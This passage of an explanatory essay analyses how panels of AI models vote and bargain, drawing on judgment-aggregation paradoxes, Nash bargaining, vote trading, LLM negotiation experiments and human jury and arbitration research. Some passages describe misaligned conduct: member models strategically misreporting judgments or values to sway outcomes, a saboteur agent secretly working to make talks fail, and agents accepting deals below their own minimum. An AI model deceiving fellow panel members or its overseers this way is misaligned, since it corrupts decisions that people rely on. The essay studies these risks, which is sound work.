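If the members' preferences are separable, the package with no safeguards is the only one that all three could prefer to the full set. Member 1, for example, prefers the full set to any package that keeps the guide but drops the warnings, the withheld route or both. The other two members' corresponding preferences rule out the remaining packages with one or two safeguards. If the members' preferences are linked, however, all three may rank the full set last of the eight packages. Lacy and Niou (2000) found in *A Problem with Referendums* that a majority vote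 on linked issues can produce a result that is Pareto-dominated by every other possible result.

Linked preferences also make it hard to know how to vote. A member might want to give the hiker the route if the hiker is going alone, but withhold it if a guide who knows the way will be there. When the panel votes only on the route, this member has no straightforward answer.

One remedy is to vote on the parts in order and announce each result before the next vote. Suppose the panel has already decided to withhold the route and repeat the warnings. The vote on the guide is then a choice between two complete packages, and if all the members rank the full set last, they all vote against the guide. Lacy and Niou found that voting in sequence, like trading votes, prevents a result that every voter ranks last. But the order of the votes can decide which member gets their favourite package. Here the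 panel drops the guide and ends with member 1's favourite, but if it had voted on the route last, it might have ended with member 3's.

Sequential voting can still produce very poor outcomes, even when voters know one another's preferences and plan ahead perfectly. For *p* yes-or-no issues, Xia, Conitzer and Lang's *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* constructs cases in which the winner is Pareto-dominated by 2^*p* − *p*(*p* + 1)/2 alternatives. For ten issues, that is 969 of the 1,023 other packages. This doesn't contradict Lacy and Niou's result, which rules out only a winner that is worse for everyone than all the others. The construction needs at least 2*p*² + 1 voters, or 201 for ten issues, so it doesn't show that a panel of three or five models could do this badly.

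Another remedy is to let voters see the overall result and revise their votes in further rounds, as Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014) proposed in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*. A panel could also vote on whole packages instead of their parts.

### Voting on the reasons

A panel can also split a decision into the reasons for it. Suppose the developer allows a full answer about the crossing only if the hiker is experienced, the hiker is well equipped, and the forecast is good. Each member doubts a different condition.

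| | Experienced? | Well equipped? | Good forecast? | Answer fully? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition and then applies the developer's rule, it answers fully, even though its members would unanimously vote against answering fully if asked directly.

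List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example with the same structure. Three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to give it up only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three reject the sacrifice.

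Legal scholars call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. In the standard case, three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each point, which makes the defendant liable, but two of the three judges would find for the defendant. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar observations back to Poisson in 1837.

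### Why a different voting rule does not remove the conflict

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They assumed that each member accepts or rejects every statement in question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. The group should meet the same standard, and its procedure should satisfy three conditions:

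- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of views that rational members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the members' verdicts on it, in the same way for every statement.

No procedure can do all of this when the statements include two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

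To prove this for a panel of three, suppose member 1 thinks that the hiker is experienced and that the forecast is good. Member 2 accepts only the first claim, and member 3 accepts only the second. Each claim then has two supporters, and so does the statement that they are not both true. A procedure that treats all members alike and all statements alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. So is rejecting all three, because rejecting the last one means accepting that both claims are true.

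Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, because a group may have good reasons to treat premises and conclusions differently, but weakening it does not help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Franz Dietrich and Christian List later let the procedure treat statements differently, as long as the verdict on each depended only on the votes on that statement. They also required the group to accept whatever all its members accept. For sufficiently connected sets of statements, only a dictatorship meets these requirements.

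Some panels will never face this problem because of how their members disagree. List and Pettit describe groups whose members can be arranged in a single line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the majority's views are the same as the middle member's, so they are consistent.

The same applies to the safeguards if one member wants only the warnings repeated, a second also wants a guide, and a third wants all three safeguards. A majority vote on each safeguard then produces the second member's package. So this fault can't arise when a panel's members differ only in how cautious they are, but it can when they worry about different things. Developers often choose varied models to make their errors less alike, and that variety can also lead to the paradox.

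A panel can also require more than a majority. If there are *k* statements, accepting only those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees consistency. The hiker's case has four statements, the three conditions and the conclusion, so each needs more than three quarters of the votes, which means all three votes on a panel of three. The panel would decline to give a full answer but take no position on any of the conditions, so it could not tell the hiker which one was the problem. On many other questions, it would reach no decision.

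### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

A panel can decide by premises, voting on the conditions and deriving its answer from the results, or by conclusion, voting only on the answer. Deciding by premises gives the panel a consistent set of findings that it can publish and apply to later cases. A panel that decides by conclusion never overrules a unanimous answer, but it may have no shared reason to offer.

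All three members decline to give a full answer, each for a reason that the other two reject. Their doubts add up instead of cancelling out, because one failed condition is enough to rule out a full answer. Mongin's argument about spurious unanimity therefore supports following the votes on the premises less than it may seem to.

Suppose that each condition was as likely as not to hold before anyone voted, and that each member is right about each condition 70% of the time, with all errors independent. When two members affirm a condition and one denies it, the no cancels one yes, and the remaining yes makes the condition 70% likely to hold. If all three conditions pass this way, the chance that they all hold is 0.7³, or about 34%. The panel that decides by premises goes wrong because it treats three likely conditions as certain. For all three conditions together to be more likely than not,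 the members would have to be right roughly 80% of the time.

Deciding by conclusion isn't always more accurate. With the same members, when all three conditions hold, a panel correctly gives a full answer 48% of the time if it decides by premises and 27% if it decides by conclusion. When exactly one condition fails, it wrongly gives a full answer 13% of the time by premises and 6% by conclusion. A developer might therefore choose to decide by premises if avoiding needless refusals matters most, or by conclusion if avoiding dangerous answers matters most. If the panel has estimates of its members' reliability, it can calculate the chance that all the conditions hold instead of using either method.

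Deciding by premises also requires the members to agree on what the premises are. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A member might be more confident that this hiker should not get a full answer than about the forecast or the equipment, and so reason backwards that one of the conditions must fail.

Voting on each part also gives members a reason to misreport their views. In the hiker's case, member 1 could prevent the full answer by falsely denying that the hiker is well equipped, since that condition would then lose two votes to one. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) extends this concern to many ways of combining judgments on three or more connected issues. Whether members misreport depends on how much they know about the others' judgments and whether they care only about the outcome or also about being truthful. A model that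 has read the other members' answers during deliberation has the information it would need to do this.

### Towards restriction or towards permission

The safeguards panel is more restrictive than any of its members, and the panel that votes on conditions is more permissive. Majority voting can have either effect, even when the vote is on safeguards. If each member wants a different single safeguard, none gets a majority and the panel adopts none.

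Voting on reasons can also lead to a refusal that no member supports. Suppose the developer allows a full answer if any one of three grounds applies: the hiker is experienced, a guide is coming, or the route is easy. Member 1 accepts only that the hiker is experienced, member 2 only that a guide is coming, and member 3 only that the route is easy. Each would answer fully, but every ground loses two to one, so a panel that votes on the grounds declines. List and Pettit note that the paradox arises with both "or" and "and".

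The voting rule determines whether rewording a question can change the result. If an odd number of members vote by majority and answer consistently, asking whether to include the route gives the same result as asking whether to withhold it. But if one yes vote is enough, a single member can get the route withheld under one wording and included under the other.

The number of questions can matter too. Suppose the developer of the conditions panel had asked only whether the hiker was well prepared, meaning experienced and well equipped, and whether the forecast was good. Members 1 and 2 would have said the hiker was not well prepared, and the panel would have declined. The actual panel answers fully only because the developer split preparation into two questions.

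## When does bargaining settle on a middle option, and would a coin toss be better?

When members bargain, each compares every proposal with the fallback, because that is what it gets if talks fail. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash turned this comparison into a rule for two bargainers. A member's gain from an option is how much more it values that option than the fallback. Nash's solution is the option with the largest product of the two gains.

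Suppose the members of Panel A are bargaining over the winter crossing. Member 1 values full guidance (F) at 10 and declining (D) at 0, while member 2 values F at 0 and D at 10. Failing to agree is worth 0 to both. The table shows two possible values for partial guidance (P) and the average value of a fair coin toss between F and D.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0 | 0 |
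| D | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| P, if both value it at 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| P, if both value it at 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Fair toss between F and D | 5 | 5 | 25 |

F and D each leave one member with no gain, so P wins among the three responses at either value. Using the product also avoids the rescue panel's problem, where the decision depended on the scale used for each member's values. Multiplying all of member 2's values by nine makes every product nine times as large, so the same option wins.

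Members who have never heard of Nash's rule may still follow it. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested that the bargainer less willing to risk a breakdown will make the next concession. Suppose both members value P at 6, and member 1 has come down to P while member 2 still insists on D. Member 2 gets 10 if it wins, 0 if the talks fail and 6 if it gives way, so it should insist only if it thinks the chance of a breakdown is below 40%. Member 1 gets nothing from D, so it loses nothing by standing firm. Member 2 therefore gives way and they settle on P. If both valued P at 4, member 2 would tolerate a 60% risk, but it would still give way.

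### When both members would rather toss a coin

If both members value P at 6, both prefer it to the toss. If they value it at 4, both prefer the toss, but a panel that can choose only F, P or D still picks P by 16 to 0. It would pick P even if each member valued it at 0.1. The fault comes from leaving lotteries off the list of options. Nash's own theory lets bargainers agree on a lottery, so the toss would win by 25 to 16.

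Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, give a general form of the test. Their example is a couple who rank an Italian, an English and a Chinese restaurant in opposite orders, with the English one in the middle for both. Set each person's favourite at 1 and their worst option at 0, and let *t₁* and *t₂* be the values they put on the middle option. If the two people count equally, the middle option is the efficient choice when

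*t₁* + *t₂* > 1.

If the sum is below 1, both members prefer some lottery to the middle option. A lottery that gives member 1's favourite with probability *p*, and member 2's favourite otherwise, is worth *p* to member 1 and 1 − *p* to member 2. Both prefer it to the middle option if *p* is above *t₁* and below 1 − *t₂*, and such a *p* exists exactly when *t₁* + *t₂* is less than 1. The coin may have to be biased. If member 1 values P at 0.7 and member 2 values it at 0.2, a fair toss would be worse than P for member 1, but a lottery with a 75% chance of F would be better than P for both.

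This changes the verdict on Panel A, because a lottery between F and D can dominate P even though neither option does so alone. The members' rankings were enough to distinguish Panel A's compromise from Panel B's blunder, but they don't show whether a lottery would be better. That depends on how strongly each member prefers one option to another. A developer could ask each member for the lowest chance of getting its favourite option, and otherwise its worst, that it would accept in place of P. If the two answers add up to less than 100%, both members would prefer some lottery between F and D to P.

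The members may have a reason to answer dishonestly. Suppose the panel chooses P if the reported values add up to more than 1, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Member 1 values P at 0.9 and member 2 values it at 0.4, so P is the efficient choice. But member 2 prefers the toss, which is worth 0.5 to it, and can get it by reporting 0. Börgers and Postl proved that no rule avoids this problem completely when each member's value for the middle option is private and could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. To keep members honest, a rule has to give a member that reports a higher value for P a lower chance of getting its favourite. They calculated that the best rules of this kind lose surprisingly little efficiency.

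Language models do not reliably follow such incentives anyway. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in an auction where honest bidding is the best strategy. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. The other did so in only 3.3% of its trials, although its bids were close to its valuation.

The calculation treats an even chance of 10 or 0 as worth 5, but a member might think it wrong to leave a dangerous decision to chance and so value the toss at less than 5. The test also measures only what the members want. If full guidance would get this hiker killed, a fair toss gives an even chance of that, even if every member likes the odds. The test is still useful if nobody tosses a coin, because it identifies compromises that both members value very little.

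### Who benefits if the panel fails to agree?

So far, failing to agree has been equally bad for both members. Suppose instead that the developer makes the panel decline whenever its members cannot agree, which may seem cautious. The fallback is now worth 0 to member 1 and 10 to member 2. Member 2 can get its favourite outcome by rejecting everything else, so it has no reason to compromise. Even if both members valued P at 9, the panel would decline. If the fallback were full guidance, member 1 would have the same power.

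A smaller advantage shifts the result partway. Suppose both members value P at 6, and the fallback is to pass the request to a human reviewer, which is worth 0 to member 1 and 5 to member 2. P gives them gains of 6 and 1 over the fallback, with a product of 6. If lotteries are available, Nash's solution is a 62.5% chance of P and a 37.5% chance of D, which gives gains of 3.75 and 2.5 and a product of about 9.4. Member 2 gets a better deal only because it loses less if bargaining fails.

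A fallback that is very bad for both members weakens the product rule's bias towards the middle. If failing to agree is worth −10 to each, the gains from F are 20 and 10, with a product of 200, and D has the same product. If P is worth 4 to each, its product is 14 × 14 = 196, so P loses even without lotteries. The worse the fallback, the closer P's value must be to 5, the value of a fair coin toss, for P to win. However, members facing such a fallback may accept the first tolerable offer.

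A developer can reduce a single member's power to hold out by requiring less than unanimity. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects such as a drone delivery scheme, where a deal needed four votes. A package consisted of one of four options on each of five issues, so each project had 1,024 possible packages. Each agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total below which it was better off with no deal. One agent was a saboteur whose secret goal was for the talks to fail. In every project, between seven and ten packages met the minimums of all four other agents, who could have passed any of them without the saboteur's vote.

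In the main setting, where the researchers had told two of the four honest agents to bargain hard, groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents reached a deal in only 47% of games and groups of Grok-4.1-Fast agents in only 41.5%. Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the offers that met their own minimum, and Grok's rejected 81%. The saboteur usually voted no, so one more rejection was enough to block a deal. In later versions, where each agent kept trust scores for the others, many failed games still included a proposal that was good enough for every honest agent but lost because one hard bargainer voted with the saboteur. The hard bargainer noticed in only 0.8% of these cases that its vote was decisive. So a four-fifths rule gives little protection against holdouts if one member always refuses.

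### Trading votes

Members who are deciding several issues can also bargain by trading votes. For example, one member might vote for another's warning in return for a vote for its own. These trades let members express how much they care about each issue, and Lacy and Niou found that they can also prevent a result that everyone ranks last. But a trade between two members can hurt a third, and if every pair trades, all the members can end up worse off. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) shows how this happens.

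Suppose a panel of three votes on six details of its reply, and every vote splits two to one. Each member loses on two details and wins on the other four. Getting its way is worth 3 to a member on each detail it loses and 2 on each detail it wins, so without trading it gets 4 × 2 = 8.

Members 1 and 2 now make a deal. Member 2 switches sides on a detail where member 1 is outvoted, and member 1 does the same for member 2. Each gains 3 and gives up 2. Member 3 was on the winning side of both votes, so it loses 4. The other two pairs then make similar deals on the remaining details.

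| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After 1 and 2 trade | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| After 1 and 3 also trade | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| After 2 and 3 also trade | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each trade helped both members who made it, but the final reply is Pareto-dominated by the one they would have written without trading. No pair wants to undo its own deal, because both members would lose 1. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for a group but that systematic trading can be bad for everyone. Uslaner and Davis (1975) found in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that the paradox also occurs when decisions must be unanimous, so a stricter voting rule does not necessarily help.

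The trouble comes from limiting deals to pairs. All three members together could cancel the trades and go from 6 back to 8. Casella and Palfrey (2018) proved in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* that if groups of any size can trade, and stop only when no group can gain from another trade, the result is never Pareto-dominated. If it were, the whole committee could gain from another trade, so trading would not have stopped. They also proved that some sequence of trades always reaches such a stopping point. The proof assumes separable preferences, so it does not cover safeguards that are useless in combination. For an AI panel, the result suggests that private deals between two members are riskier than offers that every member can see and answer.

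### How language models bargain

*Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which agents based on GPT-3.5 each started with a random number between 0 and 100 and had to agree on one number, with no instructions on how to do so. In each round, every agent saw the others' numbers and chose a new one with a short explanation. The agents most often moved to the average of all the current numbers. Across 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final number was usually close to the average of the starting ones.

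Two members who bargained like this over the winter crossing would end up at partial guidance even in Panel B, just as if the panel had averaged their first choices. But the agents in the experiment had no reason to prefer one number to another and only had to agree, so averaging made sense. The experiment does not show that models would choose a middle option they think is bad.

The other runs fit the theory of holding out quite well. When Chen and colleagues told one agent to be stubborn and another to be suggestible, the suggestible one moved to the stubborn one's number. Two stubborn agents often got stuck, and two suggestible ones sometimes swapped positions round after round. In one run, an agent moved towards 81 because it wrongly believed that all the others were about to move there. The others then followed it, but the group never reached agreement.

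Newer models do not always split the difference, as the hard bargainers in Sarker and colleagues' games show, but they value flexibility in others. In one version of the games, the agents chose their own criteria for deciding whom to trust and reported how much weight they gave each. Across six model configurations, willingness to compromise received between 16.5% and 34.7% of the weight. Only consistency with a party's stated priorities received more, between 38.2% and 61.7%, while obstruction received at most 4.9%. These self-reported weights may not reflect what drove the agents' judgments. If they are accurate, a member that refuses to compromise for a good reason may lose some trust, though it may also earn some for being consistent.

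That trust could matter later, because in the games where the researchers analysed individual votes, agents were 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept an offer from a proposer they trusted than an equally acceptable offer from one they distrusted. Much of this difference reflects justified suspicion of the saboteur. The games also can't show whether models prefer compromise when it is a mistake, because the researchers designed the projects so that any good deal required compromise.

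Agents can agree often and still make bad deals. Without step-by-step reasoning, groups of GPT-5.4-Mini agents agreed in 99.5% of their games, but in 67.8% of those deals some agent had accepted less than its own minimum. With reasoning, they still agreed in 95.5% of games, and the share of such deals fell to 14.7%. An agent that accepts less than its minimum is worse off than if the talks had failed. Its consent is therefore poor evidence that the deal was good for it, though the deal is not necessarily Pareto-dominated, since the others may have gained.

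Albayaydh and Zhao found that pairs of agents bargaining in free conversation agreed in about 97% of trials with one model and 93.3% with another. Both models agreed in every trial when they followed a fixed procedure for making and answering offers. They also cite a 2024 study by Tim Davidson and colleagues in which models often accepted dominated offers. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that this kind of weakness may come from training on human feedback, which can teach models to agree with whoever they are talking to. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain Sarker and colleagues' hard bargainers, whose instructions apparently overcame any habit of agreeing.

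### Training models to reach a shared plan

Developers can also train models to settle. In *Learning to Negotiate*, the reward depends on more than whether the two copies of the model agreed, but it does not measure whether the plan is good for each side. It works in three steps:

1. After each turn, a judge model reads the latest exchange and decides whether both agents have explicitly accepted the same concrete plan. Its instructions tell it to reject vague principles and cases where one agent has given in unwillingly.
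2. Once the agents agree, one of them writes up the plan.
3. The judge model gives the write-up a single score from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", the researchers' term for expanding everyone's ability to understand, act, help others and grow.

The scoring instructions tell the judge to reward plans in which everyone wins more and warn against compromises in which everyone loses a little. The judge sees both personas but never scores how far the plan meets each persona's goal. With one agent trying to minimise cost and the other to maximise quality, a plan that sacrifices quality could still score well if the write-up makes it sound good for everyone.

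In one published example, a therapist's client has confessed to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent's persona is to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other's is to seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model's answer is to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, which it wrote "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client may refuse, and then the therapist keeps the secret, the prisoner stays in prison and the second agent gets nothing it wanted. A judge model nevertheless preferred this answer to the untrained model's and called it a "realistic synthesis".

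A deadlock scores nothing, so agents can do better by agreeing even to a plan that the judge considers coercive, which scores 1. This incentive affected few cases, though, because only about 3% of the negotiations in training failed. Most of the learning came from differences in score between plans that the agents had agreed on. During training, the agreement rate on test problems rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

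Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean "premature compromise" and suggest measuring how well the final plan meets both agents' objectives. When GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's resolutions with the original model's, it chose the trained model's in 57% to 63% of the cases where its verdict was consistent. But such judgments are uncertain. On a sample of 100 negotiations, GPT-5.2 gave the same Collective Agency score as the training judge only 28% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.24.

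Another approach is to compare a compromise with each side's view separately. Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, using 2,400 pairs of opposing opinions about whether public places feel safe or welcoming. In one pair, the first person feels safe because neighbours know one another, and the second wants more security in the local park after dark. One proposed compromise, having volunteers run evening activities in the park, addresses both concerns, while another, installing lights and cameras, addresses only the second.

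For each pair, a separate model estimated how close in feeling each proposal was to each person's view, and the researchers kept the proposals whose two estimates were closest to equal. They also asked 50 people to judge a sample of the compromises. The most acceptable ones came from a method that fed the separate model's estimates back to the writing model so it could revise its proposals. The researchers then used the results to train smaller models.

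Scoring each side separately can reveal a plan that helps only one side, which a single overall score may miss. But equal scores do not show that a compromise is good. A value of 4 for each member is as balanced as 6 for each, but only the second passes the coin-toss test. To guard against bad compromises, a reward would also have to depend on how much each side gains over the fallback and whether both would prefer another option or a lottery.

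## What do human juries and committees show about compromises nobody wanted?

A jury is in much the same position as a bargaining panel. Its members usually have to agree, and if they can't, the jury is hung and there can be a second trial. Suppose half the jurors in a murder trial want to convict and half want to acquit. If manslaughter is also available, they may settle on it even though none of them thinks it is the right verdict. Lawyers call this a compromise verdict. In a civil trial, jurors who think the defendant is liable can accept a low award in return for the others agreeing to find liability.

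### How courts treat compromise verdicts

In a Mississippi case published by Justia, motorcycle riders sued a tractor driver. The first jury found for the riders but awarded only a fraction of their uncontested damages. Unless the riders were partly to blame, the driver owed them either the full amount or nothing, so that award is hard to justify on any view of the facts. The trial judge decided that the jurors had compromised and ordered a new trial. The second jury found for the driver, and the state's supreme court upheld the judge's decision.

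Courts object to these bargains because the size of an award should not influence the decision about whether the defendant was at fault. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1992) gave this reason for allowing a new trial when jurors have traded concessions on fault for concessions on damages. A second trial on damages alone would not be enough. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (1949) quoted an earlier authority that called such a verdict "wholly invalid", because the defendant would never have had a proper decision on liability.

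Judges generally can't ask jurors what they said in the jury room, so they have to infer a compromise from the result. According to a decision summarised by the New York Appellate Digest (2015), the signs are a serious injury, a sharp dispute about liability and inexplicably low damages. But low damages can also mean the jurors doubted the injury. The Appellate Court of Illinois (1990) refused to presume a compromise on liability where the evidence supported the jury's finding and the defendant had conceded that the trial was fair.

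These cases show that judges take the problem seriously, but not how common it is. A compromise reaches an appeal court only if one side challenges it, and a plausible award may never arouse suspicion.

Some compromises may also be defensible. *A Compromise Approach to Compromise Verdicts* (Abramowicz, 2001) suggests that "mixed verdicts" could be a promising way to accommodate different views about how to decide legal questions. Suppose an injury cost the plaintiff $100,000 and there is a 40% chance that the defendant was at fault. Awarding nothing has a 60% chance of being exactly right, but would otherwise be wrong by $100,000. Awarding $40,000 is certain to be wrong, but never by more than $60,000. Someone who mainly wants to avoid large errors could prefer the $40,000 award.

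### What happens when jurors have a middle verdict?

In criminal trials, the law itself often creates the middle option by letting jurors convict on a lesser charge. One argument for this is that jurors who can't compromise may pressure the minority into giving in. In California, jurors may discuss a lesser offence at any time, but they can't return a verdict on it until they have acquitted the defendant of the greater one (*People v. Kurtzman*, FindLaw).

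Removing the middle verdict can lead people to a result they would not otherwise choose. Kaplan and Simon's *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* describes an experiment by the psychologist Neil Vidmar based on a shooting. 54% of the simulated jurors acquitted when the only alternative was first-degree murder, but 8% did when they could also choose second-degree murder or manslaughter. Many of those who acquitted when they had only two choices probably thought the defendant was guilty of a lesser crime. These figures count individual jurors, so they measure the appeal of a middle verdict and not the effect of bargaining over it.

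In *Effects of Reasonable Doubt Definition and Inclusion of a Lesser Charge*, Koch and Devine (1999) divided 237 students into 49 mock juries of four to seven people, who read an edited transcript of a real murder trial and deliberated until they were unanimous. Adding a lesser charge raised the total number of convictions, but only when the instructions left "reasonable doubt" undefined. When the instructions defined it in terms of being "firmly convinced" of guilt, more juries convicted of murder. The two changes affected the students' private preferences differently from the juries' verdicts, so polling jurors before deliberation would not have been enough to predict the effect on verdicts.

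Scotland long had a third criminal verdict, "not proven", which had the same legal effect as "not guilty". Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022), in *Beyond Doubt*, say that many people saw it as falling between the other two. *Not proven*, in Scottish Legal News, called it an "easy 'get out option'" that let jurors stop deliberating without a more rigorous discussion.

The best evidence comes from a mock-jury study, the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*. Ormston explains in *Getting inside the jury room* that the study put 863 people on 64 juries, which had up to 90 minutes to deliberate. Half of the juries could choose "not proven". Of those 32 juries, 26 acquitted, 24 of them by choosing "not proven".

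Individual jurors were less likely to favour conviction when "not proven" was available, both before and after deliberation. Many also understood the verdict to mean that the accused was probably guilty but that the prosecution had not proved it. A juror who thinks that may choose "not proven" as a first preference. The results therefore show that a middle verdict is popular, but not that jurors split the difference by adopting a verdict they would each reject.

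The same study gives better evidence of jurors giving way, because they changed their minds more often when the jury had to be unanimous. Of the 25 unanimity juries that began with a majority for acquittal, only one failed to reach a verdict, compared with five of the six that began with a majority for guilty. The Scottish Government suggests that jurors in the minority may shift partly to end deliberations. But persuasion could also explain much of the movement, particularly towards acquittal, since a juror needs only a reasonable doubt to acquit.

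Scotland has since abolished the middle verdict for new trials from 1 January 2026, and a conviction now needs the votes of at least two thirds of the 15 jurors. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary said that people often misunderstood the verdict and that it could stigmatise the accused. She did not cite compromise between jurors as a reason.

### When a jury goes beyond its members

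Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) found in *Deliberating about Dollars* that a jury's award is often higher or lower than any of its members favoured beforehand, so discussion does more than pull people together. They studied more than 500 six-person mock juries, made up of about 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The juries considered punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Each juror first made a private judgment, and the six then deliberated towards a unanimous verdict.

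The juries systematically awarded more than the median figure their members had privately favoured before the discussion, a pattern the researchers called a severity shift. In 27% of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

The 27% includes juries that adopted their most severe member's figure, so fewer than 27% went beyond every member. If each jury had picked one member's figure at random, about 17% would have picked the highest, ignoring ties. The juries matched or exceeded their highest member's figure more often than that, which is hard to explain if they were compromising between their members' figures.

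Sunstein and colleagues attribute the shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Once jurors accept that a company deserves punishment, they can easily argue that a small sum would not hurt it but have more trouble explaining why a particular large sum is too much.

When the juries rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. Psychologists call this group polarisation, meaning that a group that already leans one way tends to lean further after talking. When the juries named dollar amounts, discussion generally raised them. Whether a jury gives a rating or a sum can therefore change the direction in which discussion moves it.

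Discussion also made dollar awards less predictable. This is a problem because defendants in similar cases could face very different awards. However, the study doesn't show that the jurors privately rejected their final verdicts. Some may have been persuaded by good arguments.

### Do arbitrators split the difference?

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom two sides use to settle a dispute. In 1997, nearly half of the top lawyers at Fortune 1000 companies said they avoided arbitration partly because they feared compromise decisions. *Beyond Baby-Splitting* (Colvin and Pike, 2013) cites that survey but argues that the fear is mostly mistaken, at least for employment disputes. The evidence is different for wage disputes, which usually have no single correct answer.

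In *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, Bloom (1987) sent experienced arbitrators cases based on real disputes over police pay in New Jersey. Different arbitrators received the same facts but different final offers from the employer and the union. If they decided on the facts alone, the offers should not have affected their decisions. These are the results for one town, North Bergen, whose case 14 arbitrators decided.

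| Employer's offer | Union's demand | Midpoint | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 7% | 6.97% |
| 3.5% | 9% | 6.25% | 5.70% |
| 0% | 9% | 4.5% | 4.30% |

Across all four towns, a rise of one percentage point in the midpoint between the offers went with a rise of 0.88 points in the award. Once Bloom accounted for the midpoint, the facts of the case explained almost nothing more. Bloom had set the offers himself, so the pattern could not have come from parties fitting their offers to the award they expected.

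But individual arbitrators rarely split the difference exactly. Only 8 of the 55 awards equalled the midpoint, and awards typically differed from the predicted figure by about 1.4 percentage points. The arbitrators' written explanations also discussed the facts. Bloom suggests that arbitrators weigh the facts, but so differently that the effects look like random noise. The sample was also small compared with the 527 exercises he mailed out.

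Using 25 invented cases, Bazerman and Farber had instead found in *Arbitrator Decision Making* (1985) that both the facts and the offers mattered, and that arbitrators relied more on the facts when the offers were far apart. Bloom looked for this shift toward the facts but did not find it. He also objected that many of the invented offers bore no sensible relation to the facts. In the earlier experiment, 196 of 1,522 awards were higher than the union's demand or lower than the employer's offer, which rarely happens in real disputes. The two experiments show that offers influence wage awards, but not that arbitrators ignore everything else.

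Disputes about legal rights look different. Colvin and Pike compared the award with the amount claimed in all 440 employment cases that the American Arbitration Association administered and closed with an award in 2008. The awards clustered at both ends, whereas compromise would have put most of them in the middle. Of the 196 awards made under arbitration procedures that employers had imposed, only 17 were between 20% and 80% of the claim. The most common result was nothing, followed by more than 80% of the claim.

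This is evidence against routine compromise but does not rule it out. If an employee claims $1 million for an injury worth $200,000, an award of $100,000 could be a compromise and still be only 10% of the claim. Compromise may also be more common where the two sides bargained over the arbitration agreement. When employees brought claims under such agreements, they received between 20% and 80% of the amount claimed in 26% of cases.

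### Forcing the arbitrator to choose a side

If an arbitrator always chooses the midpoint, each side has a reason to exaggerate. If an employer offers a 4% raise and the union demands 10%, the award is 7%. If the union demands 12% instead, the award is 8%. Final-offer arbitration removes this incentive by making the arbitrator choose one side's offer without changing it.

*The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1986) models an arbitrator who has an appropriate award in mind and chooses the offer closest to it. Suppose that award is a 6.5% rise. If the employer offers 4% and the union asks for 10%, the arbitrator chooses 4%. If the union had asked for 8%, it would have won. A union that doesn't know the arbitrator's figure must therefore weigh a larger rise against a smaller chance of getting it. If both sides fear losing, they have a reason to make more moderate offers.

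When the two offers are far apart, requiring the arbitrator to choose one of them prevents a sensible compromise as well as a mechanical one. If the offers are 2% and 11%, an arbitrator who thinks 7% is right must choose 11%, the closer of the two.

It is less clear whether final-offer arbitration helps the two sides settle without an arbitrator. *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising* (Deck, Farmer and Zeng, 2004) reports that both ordinary and final-offer arbitration should encourage settlement in theory, but that earlier studies found negotiations often broke down anyway. In a 1992 laboratory comparison, the economist Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as under ordinary arbitration. The final-offer rule therefore changes what an arbitrator can decide and negotiators' incentives, but it does not reliably make them agree.

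### The trip to Abilene

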